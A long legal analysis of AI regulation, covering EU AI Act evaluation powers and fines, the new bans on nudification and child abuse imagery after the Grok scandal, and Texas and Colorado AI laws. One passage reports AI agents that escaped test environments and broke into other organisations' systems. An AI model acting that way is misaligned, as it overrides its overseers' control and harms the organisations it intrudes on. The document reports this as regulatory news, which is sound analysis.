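The *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. Evaluators may ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. The regulation took effect on 10 August,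 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If that company could avoid a breach by delaying a launch at a cost of €50 million, the delay would be cheaper than the expected fine if the chance of the maximum fine were above one in 12.

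Article 101 allows a fine only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". This is similar to a test of reasonable care, which Article 55 never mentions. A provider that took every sensible precaution and still missed a danger might have to fix or withdraw its model, but it should not have to pay a fine. A provider can also be fined for obstructing the regulator. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

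The fines do not compensate people injured by a model, who must seek compensation under other law, such as national negligence law or the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### Does the duty reach models still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes from its scope research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. It makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. If a model breaks out of a closed test environment by accident, nobody has set up such a trial, so the Commission may not be able to rely on the exception.

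Article 2(6) also excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. This exclusion should matter less, because a developer that intends to sell a model, or products built on it, is not working solely for science.

The Commission told Tech Policy Press that a provider's obligations for a model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The wording of Article 55 supports this interpretation, since it refers to risks from the "development" of models as well as from their release and use. A recital in the Act's introduction also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, although recitals are not binding in the way that articles are.

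Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". On that view, the duty to deal with risks from development might begin only when a provider releases a model, and then cover how the provider developed it. A company that released a model in June would have to answer for how it handled the model in January. But a company that found a model too dangerous to release and kept it for internal experiments might owe no duty at all, even though such models most need careful handling.

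The Commission's reading avoids that result and gives more effect to the word "development". But Article 2(8) is specific and contains no exception for systemic risk, so a court could reasonably follow it instead. Providers have a much weaker argument when they test a model already on the market, because the exclusion covers only work before release.

Signatories of the Code have promised to assess risks throughout a model's development, including before release. A voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act, but the AI Office can examine whether signatories keep this promise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators carry out such checks.

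### A small office and its first cases

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to The Next Web's July report. Five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The EU also had to seek access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

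Staffing matters more under Article 55 than it would under a list of simple bans, because the AI Office has to read each company's criteria, judge whether they are good enough and, if necessary, test the model independently. Under Article 93, the Office can order a company to mitigate a risk only after an evaluation, so the number of evaluations it can carry out limits how many of these orders it can issue.

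Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding the Office, which can also appoint outside experts and draw on a scientific panel of 60 specialists. The Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models, which may help it learn about problems sooner. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had found out about the July attack on Hugging Face "from a corporate blog".

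So far, the AI Office has preferred talks with providers to formal enforcement. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice", and Wilson Sonsini expects it to use formal powers if those talks do not resolve its concerns. In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first reported use of the new powers, a set of formal requests for information to selected developers. The requests covered how companies secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release.

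The Code requires a company to file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

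By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the companies' lawyers will probably raise the research exemption first.

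Even if the Commission wins that argument, ordering a company to withdraw one model may achieve little. Pandit points out that the company can say it has shut that model down and now uses a different one. He wants regulators to specify the safeguards they could require, such as restricting models' internet access until the company fixes its safety problems.

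## Article 5 of the EU AI Act: the list of banned practices and its extension in 2026

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans particular practices outright, whatever the size of the AI system. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In brief, they cover:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation;
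- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone;
- building face-recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
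- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

Two more bans have applied since 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Article 5 is a closed list because it has no catch-all for similar practices.

### The conditions in the ban on predicting crime

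The ban on crime prediction shows how much a single item can leave out. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) quotes the ban, which forbids supplying or using an AI system to predict a person's risk of offending "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Software that gives every resident of a town a burglary score, using only their age, nationality and debts, would clearly break the ban, but small changes to the software would take it outside the ban's scope.

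| Condition | A near miss |
|---|---|
| The prediction concerns a person | The software forecasts which streets will have burglaries |
| The person may commit a crime | The software predicts which tenants will stop paying rent |
| The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality | The software also uses a witness report that places the person at a break-in |

The word "solely" narrows the ban most. The Act confirms that police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The exception is sensible, but a supplier could try to exploit it by adding one token fact, such as an old police stop, to a score that otherwise depends on nationality and debts. A court would then have to determine how much that fact influences the score.

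Covington reports that the Commission's guidelines further limit the ban to the police and to private actors whom the police ask to act for them. A supermarket that scores its own shoppers for the risk of theft could therefore argue that the ban does not cover it. However, the ban's own wording has no such limit. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* describes the guidelines as "non-binding", and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the ban.

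### Unlisted practices and the rest of the law

Article 5(8) leaves in place prohibitions on AI practices that break other EU law. For example, in 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €20 million for collecting people's faces from the web to build a database. The fines came more than two years before the AI Act's ban on that practice took effect and did not depend on it.

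Article 112 also weakens the negative inference. It requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list needs changing, so legislators evidently did not think they had already found every practice worth banning. But the review creates no duty for companies, and the Commission cannot add a ban by itself. Unless another law stops it, a company can keep selling a harmful unlisted system until the Parliament and the member states pass a new law.

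The best argument for treating the list as permission for whatever it leaves out is that the Act harmonises national law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw this danger in the first draft. The final Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legal basis for single-market rules, and according to its introduction, member states may not restrict AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. The Act allows stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, and national rules that protect workers better. A judge could infer from these two permissions that member states may not set stricter rules on other uses of AI.

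If Portugal banned AI systems that predict which tenants will stop paying rent, a software company could argue that the ban obstructs the single market the Act created, and would have a reasonable chance of winning. Article 5(8) would not help Portugal, because it preserves only prohibitions under EU law. A law that forbade landlords to reject tenants because of a predicted default, whether a computer or a clerk made the prediction, would be easier to defend because it would regulate renting rather than AI.

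### Grok and the duties that already applied

"Nudification" tools turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude image of them. In September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that classmates had used such an app on their photos. A youth court later sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year's probation. Legislators nevertheless left these tools out of the Act's original list of banned practices.

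The ban on manipulation did not cover apps that digitally undress people in photos. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), that ban requires a plausible causal link between a distortion of someone's behaviour and the harm. An app that undresses a girl in a photo does not trick her into doing anything. The Act did require labels on deepfakes, but labels do little to protect the people shown in them.

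The problem became a political crisis when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought the same ability to X, a major social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have Grok alter photos of real people by typing a short request. At least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material, according to the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). On 7 January, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised pictures of well-known women and of minors. X blocked Grok from undressing real people in images only after an international outcry.

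X already had a general duty to prevent this. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law of 2022, requires very large online platforms to identify, analyse and mitigate the systemic risks of their services. The duty does not depend on a list of technologies, so it applies to image generators whether or not legislators had foreseen them. Yet Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it filed. She argues that X had to include Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

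X's failure to assess Grok was a significant oversight. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people a month used the chatbot by the end of the year. Anyone seriously assessing the risks should have found that alarming. But the DSA lets each platform assess its own risks first, and regulators did not correct X's assessment before the harm occurred. The Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December 2026.

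Criminal law also applied. A 2011 directive requires member states to punish people who make or distribute child sexual abuse material, including realistic artificial images. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires them to criminalise the publication of sexual deepfakes without consent by June 2027. These laws mainly target the person who makes or shares a picture, as in Almendralejo. To convict the company behind the tool, a prosecutor would usually have to prove that it meant to help commit the crime, which is difficult when the tool also has legitimate uses, such as removing tourists from holiday photos.

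### Why legislators still extended the list

Existing law already prohibited much of what Grok's users did, even though Article 5 did not list the practice. Legislators extended the list because that law applied too late and covered too few of the companies involved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, refers in its introduction to "an urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition" and to giving companies clarity about their obligations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made the point about timing when the bans took effect, saying in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* that removing content after the harm, or being transparent about it, is "not nearly enough".

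*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the gaps. It argues that EU rules on these images act only after the harm, rely on victims to find and report the images, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites. The EU also sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas new rules in the United States and Britain require it within 48 hours.

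An audit of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. But only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. Many of the other results were old search entries whose content may have disappeared or never existed. The audit still supports the argument about small sites, because the DSA's duty to mitigate systemic risk applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

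The new bans were added to a law whose main purpose was to simplify and delay other parts of the AI Act. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who steered the law through Parliament. Finland objected that new prohibited practices would reduce predictability and could delay the law, in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in February and March.

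In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi accepts that the bans are meant to address real harms, but argues that legislators rushed them and should have used the review under Article 112. A review would have allowed more time to examine the wording and other gaps, such as the continued export of AI systems that are illegal inside the EU, but it would probably have delayed the bans. Even without a review, the bans became law about six months after the Grok scandal and took effect less than five months after that. This is fast for EU legislation, but thousands of people had already suffered the harm.

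Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new provisions or only vigorous enforcement of those it had. Her doubt is well founded for the platform X, which had a duty to assess Grok and did not. It is less convincing for an offshore site with 200,000 users, which is too small for the DSA's systemic-risk duty to apply.

### What the two new bans forbid

Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless that person has explicitly consented to that particular use. Consent to the original photo is not enough, so a woman who publishes a holiday picture of herself has not consented to someone using AI to make a nude image from it.

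Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in an existing EU directive, regardless of consent. It exempts people who have a defence under national law, such as police officers investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system can produce the material.

Paragraph 1a limits both bans. A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market or into service, breaks them if the system is intended to produce the banned material, as with an app advertised as a way to undress classmates. A provider also breaks them if the system has a different purpose but could foreseeably produce the banned material and lacks proper safeguards. A deployer, the Act's term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system, breaks the bans only by using the system to produce such material on purpose. An advertising agency does not break them if its image generator unexpectedly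 produces a nude picture.

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. Article 5 therefore appears not to cover a teenager who uses an app at home to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude, though it does cover the company that supplied the app. The teenager's conduct remains a matter for criminal law.

### A standard of care inside a ban

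The provision on foreseeable output is the most important part of the extension for the choice between bans and general duties. In the words of the European Union regulation, a provider breaks the ban if all of the following are true:

1. The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the banned output possible in practice.
2. That output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", so a single freak result is not enough.
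3. A user can obtain it "without requiring significant technical modification".
4. The system "does not have reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".

The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the output, taking into account "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and must also correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

These are largely the questions a court asks in a negligence case: whether the company should have foreseen the harm, and whether its precautions were good enough. The clause names the harm in advance, as any enumerated prohibition does, but leaves the precautions open. Recital 12 suggests some, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and giving victims a way to report it. A company may use a better method if it finds one, but it may still fail to comply after using every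 method on the list if they do not work well enough on its system.

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, each release a photo editor. Birch blocks requests that contain words such as "naked", but releases the editor even though its own testers got a nude picture in 30 of 100 attempts through simple rewording. The output is foreseeable, reproducible and easy to obtain, and the safeguard is poor, so Birch has broken the ban even though it sells the editor for improving holiday photos.

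Alder trains its model to refuse, checks every finished picture before the user sees it and suspends accounts that keep trying. Only two attempts in 1,000 succeed, and when a victim reports a new way round the filters, Alder fixes it within two days. But if users make 50,000 attempts a month, 100 pictures get through. A strict judge might doubt that this is reliable prevention, but the recital accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such pictures and match the state of the art. Alder would probably win, although the text does not specify how many failures are acceptable.

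Under the recital, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so Birch could not excuse its filter by showing that the whole industry uses it. SB 1047 was weaker on this point, because equally careless developers could have called their safety plans comparable to one another's.

Freely downloadable models are a harder case. If someone retrains such a model to remove its refusals and offers it as a nudification app, the original developer can argue that the retraining was a "significant technical modification" and that the person who did it is the one breaking the ban. But if removing the refusals takes one click in a popular program, a court might not call the modification significant. Under the recital, corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and a developer cannot recall copies from thousands of private computers. Shultz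 and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of downloadable models and gateway sites more fully.

The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans the day the bans took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Companies must therefore comply before they have final guidance on what "reasonable and adequate" means. Andreessen Horowitz complained that developers could not know in advance what SB 1047 required, and the same objection applies here.

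### The harms that stay outside

The clause is open-ended about precautions but not about harms. If Birch's editor also makes convincing videos of a teacher taking bribes, Article 5 does not require Birch to prevent them, even if the teacher loses their job and Birch foresaw it. The teacher would have to rely on defamation law, data protection law and the Act's labelling rules. The clause covers a much narrower range of harms than the systemic-risk duty in Article 55, although it applies to small companies that Article 55 does not cover.

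The new ban also leaves out some sexual images similar to those it covers. Recital 12 excludes "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed", unless they show sexually explicit activities. During the Grok scandal, many users asked the chatbot to put women in bikinis. A woman may find such a picture humiliating, especially when strangers post it under her own photo, but a company whose tool only puts people in bikinis would probably not break the ban. The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures or nudes of unidentifiable people either.

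Legislators had good reasons for these limits. The same recital protects clothes-fitting apps, medical simulations and artistic work, and the ban had to be justified as a restriction on free expression. But the ban also gives companies that want to profit from sexualised pictures a fairly precise description of what they may not show, so they can design products that fall just outside it. The DSA's general duty leaves large platforms less room to do this, since one that spreads thousands of humiliating bikini pictures may still have to assess and reduce the risk of gender-based violence.

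### Fines and the first days of enforcement

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3 per cent for a breach of Article 55. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion for a banned practice and up to €600 million for failing to mitigate a systemic risk.

The higher maximum makes sense for an app built to digitally undress people, since nobody needs to weigh its benefits. It is harder to justify for a careless provider. If Birch neglects the filters on its photo editor, it faces a maximum fine more than twice as high as if it ignored evidence that its most capable model could help someone start an epidemic. Regulators can impose less than the maximum, but the two maximums depend more on the kind of provision a company has broken than on the size of the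 danger.

Small companies face the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage, rather than the higher, as the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which might be less than its profit. An order taking the app off the market would hurt the business more. The new bans changed less for X, a much larger company, because the DSA already allowed fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover.

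National authorities and the AI Office share the job of enforcing the bans, and victims can also go to court. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement. Belgium's government had backed what it called the "Grok amendment", but its parliament had not yet set a date to vote on the law that would appoint a regulator. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the bans took effect. That is too soon to judge the law, but sites run from abroad will be difficult to reach even when every authority is in place.

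On the day the bans took effect, the European Commission used the general duty in the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed and reduced the risk of spreading nudification apps. Banning the apps made these questions easier to ask, because a store can no longer answer that the apps are legal. The DSA lets the Commission put pressure on the companies through which people find the apps, even if it cannot reach the apps' makers.

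When an AI system is built into a very large platform, as Grok is built into X, the European Union regulation makes the platform's own DSA risk assessment, safeguards and audits "the first point of entry" for examining the system. X left Grok out of three such assessments. If it did so again, the AI Office could still investigate and punish a breach of the new bans afterwards, but a danger might again go unnoticed until users found it.

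## Texas and Colorado: a list of banned purposes and a duty of reasonable care

A company can violate the EU's newest bans by neglecting its safeguards, whatever it intended. Texas also has a list of banned AI practices, but almost every ban requires proof of intent to do wrong. Colorado instead enacted a duty of reasonable care to prevent AI discrimination in 2024, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. Both states regulate everyday AI, such as chatbots and hiring software, not just the most powerful models.

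### The Texas bans and their tests of intent

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state. It contains seven main bans.

| Banned practice | Who must obey | What the state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Everyone | The developer or deployer "intentionally aims" at this |
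| Social scoring that leads to unrelated or unjustified bad treatment, or infringes legal rights | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying people from biometric data, or from images gathered without consent, in a way that infringes their rights | Government bodies | The purpose of identifying a specific person |
| Infringing rights under the US Constitution | Everyone | "Sole intent" to do so |
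| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Everyone except many insurers | Intent to discriminate |
| Producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | Everyone | "Sole intent" to do so |
| Sexual text conversations in which the system poses as a child | Everyone | Intentional development or distribution of such a system |

"Sole intent" is the hardest of these tests to meet. An app might let users put people in photos into new clothes or remove the clothes they are wearing. Its maker could cite the first function as evidence that illegal deepfakes were not its only purpose. A police department that uses AI to track protesters can likewise say, perhaps truthfully, that it also wants to prevent crime.

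Under one provision of the Act, the state does not have to show that a company had a bad motive. The provision treats a breach of Texas's older biometric privacy law as a breach of the Act. That older law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing their fingerprints or face geometry for commercial purposes.

Much of the list repeats existing law. The discrimination ban covers only discrimination that other laws already forbid, and the ban on sexual images refers to two existing crimes. For these practices, the Act mainly adds civil penalties that the attorney general can seek.

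The Act also overrides any city or county rule on the use of AI. Austin, for example, could not ban a practice that the state's list omits. The Act has no savings clause for negligence claims, but it does not expressly remove them either, so they probably survive.

### A chatbot that encourages suicide by accident

Suppose Birch, the imaginary developer, sells a chatbot as a companion for lonely people. Birch trains it to agree with its users, because agreement keeps them subscribed. When testers pretend to be suicidal, the chatbot encourages them in 40 of 1,000 conversations. Birch could fix most of this in a month, but it releases the chatbot anyway. A 19-year-old then describes a plan to kill himself, the chatbot tells him the plan makes sense, and he dies.

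Encouraging suicide is on the Texas list, but Birch has probably not broken the ban. The Act bans developing or deploying a system "in a manner that intentionally aims" at the harm, and Birch aimed to sell subscriptions. The test results show that Birch knew about the danger, and the attorney general could argue that releasing the chatbot anyway was as bad as wanting the result, but knowing that something may happen is different from aiming at it. If the chatbot had encouraged suicide in 990 of the 1,000 tests, a court might infer the aim from the numbers.

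Birch would have been even safer legally if it had run no tests, because the state would have had no evidence that Birch knew anything. Under a duty of reasonable care, not testing would have been evidence against it.

Even if the state could prove intent, the attorney general would have to give Birch 60 days' notice and could not sue if Birch cured the violation in that time, documented the cure and changed its internal policies. The state could argue that the violation is "uncurable" because a death cannot be undone, and the Act sets penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for uncurable violations. But Birch could argue that the violation was the way it deployed the chatbot, and that retraining the chatbot would cure it. If a company fails to cure a curable violation, the penalty is only $10,000 to $12,000, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

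The other obstacle is a set of defences. A company is not liable for a prohibited use by somebody else. It is also not liable if it discovers a violation through users' feedback or testing, or by following state agencies' guidelines. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review is also protected if it substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but compliance alone is not a defence.

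These defences fit poorly with a test of intent, because a company rarely needs to investigate its own product to learn what it intended. They make more sense for a large company whose managers find out that one team has built something illegal. They are also oddly broad. The version of HB 149 that its sponsor, Capriglione, first introduced protected a company that "discovers and cures" a violation, but the enacted text mentions only discovery. Read literally, it would protect Birch because Birch found the problem before release, even though Birch then ignored it. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

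Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The office can demand information from a company after a consumer complains through an online portal, but the Act gave it until 1 September 2026 to open the portal, eight months after the bans took effect.

### The duty of care in Texas's first draft

Texas's earlier bill, HB 1709, contained a general duty of care. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed it in December 2024. The bill, copied in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), would have required developers, distributors and deployers to "use reasonable care to protect consumers" from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The duty would have applied to "high-risk" systems, which were a substantial factor in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

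HB 1709 also listed bans, and several were much wider than those Texas enacted. Its main ban on manipulation covered deceptive techniques with "the objective or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in harmful ways, as the EU's does. Its ban on sexual deepfakes covered any system "capable of producing" an illegal one, which could have included almost every image generator.

Capriglione argued that Texas had to act because the federal government had not, and presented the bill as a way to "accelerate responsible AI", according to Pluribus News. Opponents focused on its cost. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) argued that "heavy-handed" regulation across all industries would raise costs for Texas businesses. Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, expected a "furious battle" like the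 one over SB 1047 in California.

HB 1709 went to a committee on 14 March 2025, the last action BillTrack50 lists for it. HB 149 was proposed the same day, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). It had no duty of care or impact assessments, and its bans were much narrower than those in HB 1709. The House passed HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 and the Senate by 31 to 0.

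Section 552.105(c) still refers to the old duty. It creates a presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. HB 1709 gave this presumption to companies that carried out their duties under the bill, and the first version of HB 149 gave it to companies that took care not to violate the bans. The final text gives it to everyone, with no conditions.

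The change left the law poorly matched to the problem legislators had described. A Texas Legislature analysis of HB 149 reports testimony that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions", and the Act's statement of purpose mentions protecting people from "reasonably foreseeable risks". But the bans require intent, so they do not cover inadvertent harm, and a court cannot use a statement of purpose to remove that requirement.

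### Colorado's duty and its list of steps

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on 17 May 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". The law defined such discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, race, sex or disability, so the state did not have to prove intent.

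The duty covered only discrimination in eight fields, including employment, housing, insurance and health care. It would not have applied to Birch's chatbot, which isn't used to make decisions about anyone's job or home.

The law added specific steps. A developer mainly had to give its customers documents about the system's data, limits and risks. A deployer had to:

1. adopt a risk-management policy and keep it up to date;
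2. complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification;
3. review each system annually to ensure that it was not causing discrimination;
4. tell people before using the system in a decision about them, and publish a summary of the systems in use;
5. give people the reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal;
6. notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination.

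Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the policy, the assessment and the public summary.

If the attorney general had sued a company that met these requirements, the court would have presumed that the company had used reasonable care unless the state produced evidence to the contrary. This "rebuttable presumption" gave companies a more definite target than SB 1047 would have, but less protection than a safe harbour, because the state could still win.

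### How the steps could stand in for the duty

A hypothetical hospital group in Denver uses a program to choose which job applicants to interview. The program marks applicants down for career gaps. It selects 30 per cent of the men but only 15 per cent of equally qualified women, many of whom have taken time off to raise children. The hospital group has a risk-management policy and sends all the required notices. It relies on the seller's documents for its impact assessment and reports no known risk. In its annual review, it compares results by race but not by sex.

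A careful employer would compare the selection rates for men and women, which would take an analyst two days, but the law's list does not mention that test. If the listed steps cost $45,000, the comparison costs $10,000 and the compliance manager has $50,000, the manager will probably pay for the listed steps, because completing them gives the employer the presumption of reasonable care. If other employers make the same choice, people will start to assume that reasonable care means only completing the list. Unlisted precautions will then seem optional, just as unlisted practices can seem permitted under a list of bans.

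The attorney general could still have rebutted the presumption by showing how easy and obvious the comparison was. A court could also have found that the hospital group had not completed the required steps, because some of them included standards. The risk-management policy had to be "reasonable", and an annual review that ignored sex would arguably not "ensure" that the system was free of discrimination.

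The drafting was also circular. A deployer earned the presumption by complying with "this section", but the section began with the duty of reasonable care. Read literally, the text required a company to have used reasonable care before it could be presumed to have done so, which would have made the presumption useless. A court would more likely have read the phrase to mean only the section's specific steps.

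The law's savings clause confined the presumption to the attorney general's cases, so a woman who was rejected for a job and sued under employment discrimination law would not have had to overcome it.

In Texas, the same hospital group would break HB 149 only if it intended to select fewer women. Under the Act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. Even an employer that learned of the gap and kept using the program might not be liable. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 constitutional case, the US Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A Texas court could well follow that definition. The rejected women could still sue under Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act, which allows claims based on unjustified effects without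 proof of intent.

### Why Colorado repealed the duty

According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), Governor Polis signed the 2024 law "with reservations", warning that compliance would be complex and that a patchwork of state laws could hamper innovation. He later convened a working group to revise the law, and the legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026.

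Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiations between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and groups worried about the costs. Many in the technology industry predicted that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites outside influence from the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its AI Act.

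The AI company xAI increased the pressure by challenging the law in federal court, which temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. His office said it would help keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to a statement summarised in MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026).

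No company ever had to obey the duty of care, so none of this is evidence that it failed in practice. Much of the predictable cost came from paperwork that the duty did not require. Colorado could have cut the assessments and kept the duty. The proposals that the Colorado General Assembly collected for amending the law included dropping the presumption. The legislature instead removed the duty along with most of the steps. New York's legislature had removed its ban on unreasonable risk two months earlier.

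### Notices and human review instead

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences decisions in seven fields, which do not include legal services. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the new law "drops the duty-of-care standard and annual impact assessments". The law still covers more than California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which start the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that Colorado's law applies to organisations of every size and to tools that merely assist a human decision.

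The Denver hospital group will have to give notice before it uses the program. If it rejects a woman, it will have 30 days to describe the decision and the program's role in it. She will be able to ask how to correct inaccurate data about her and to request a review by a trained person who has the authority to overrule the program and does not simply accept its output. But the group will have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

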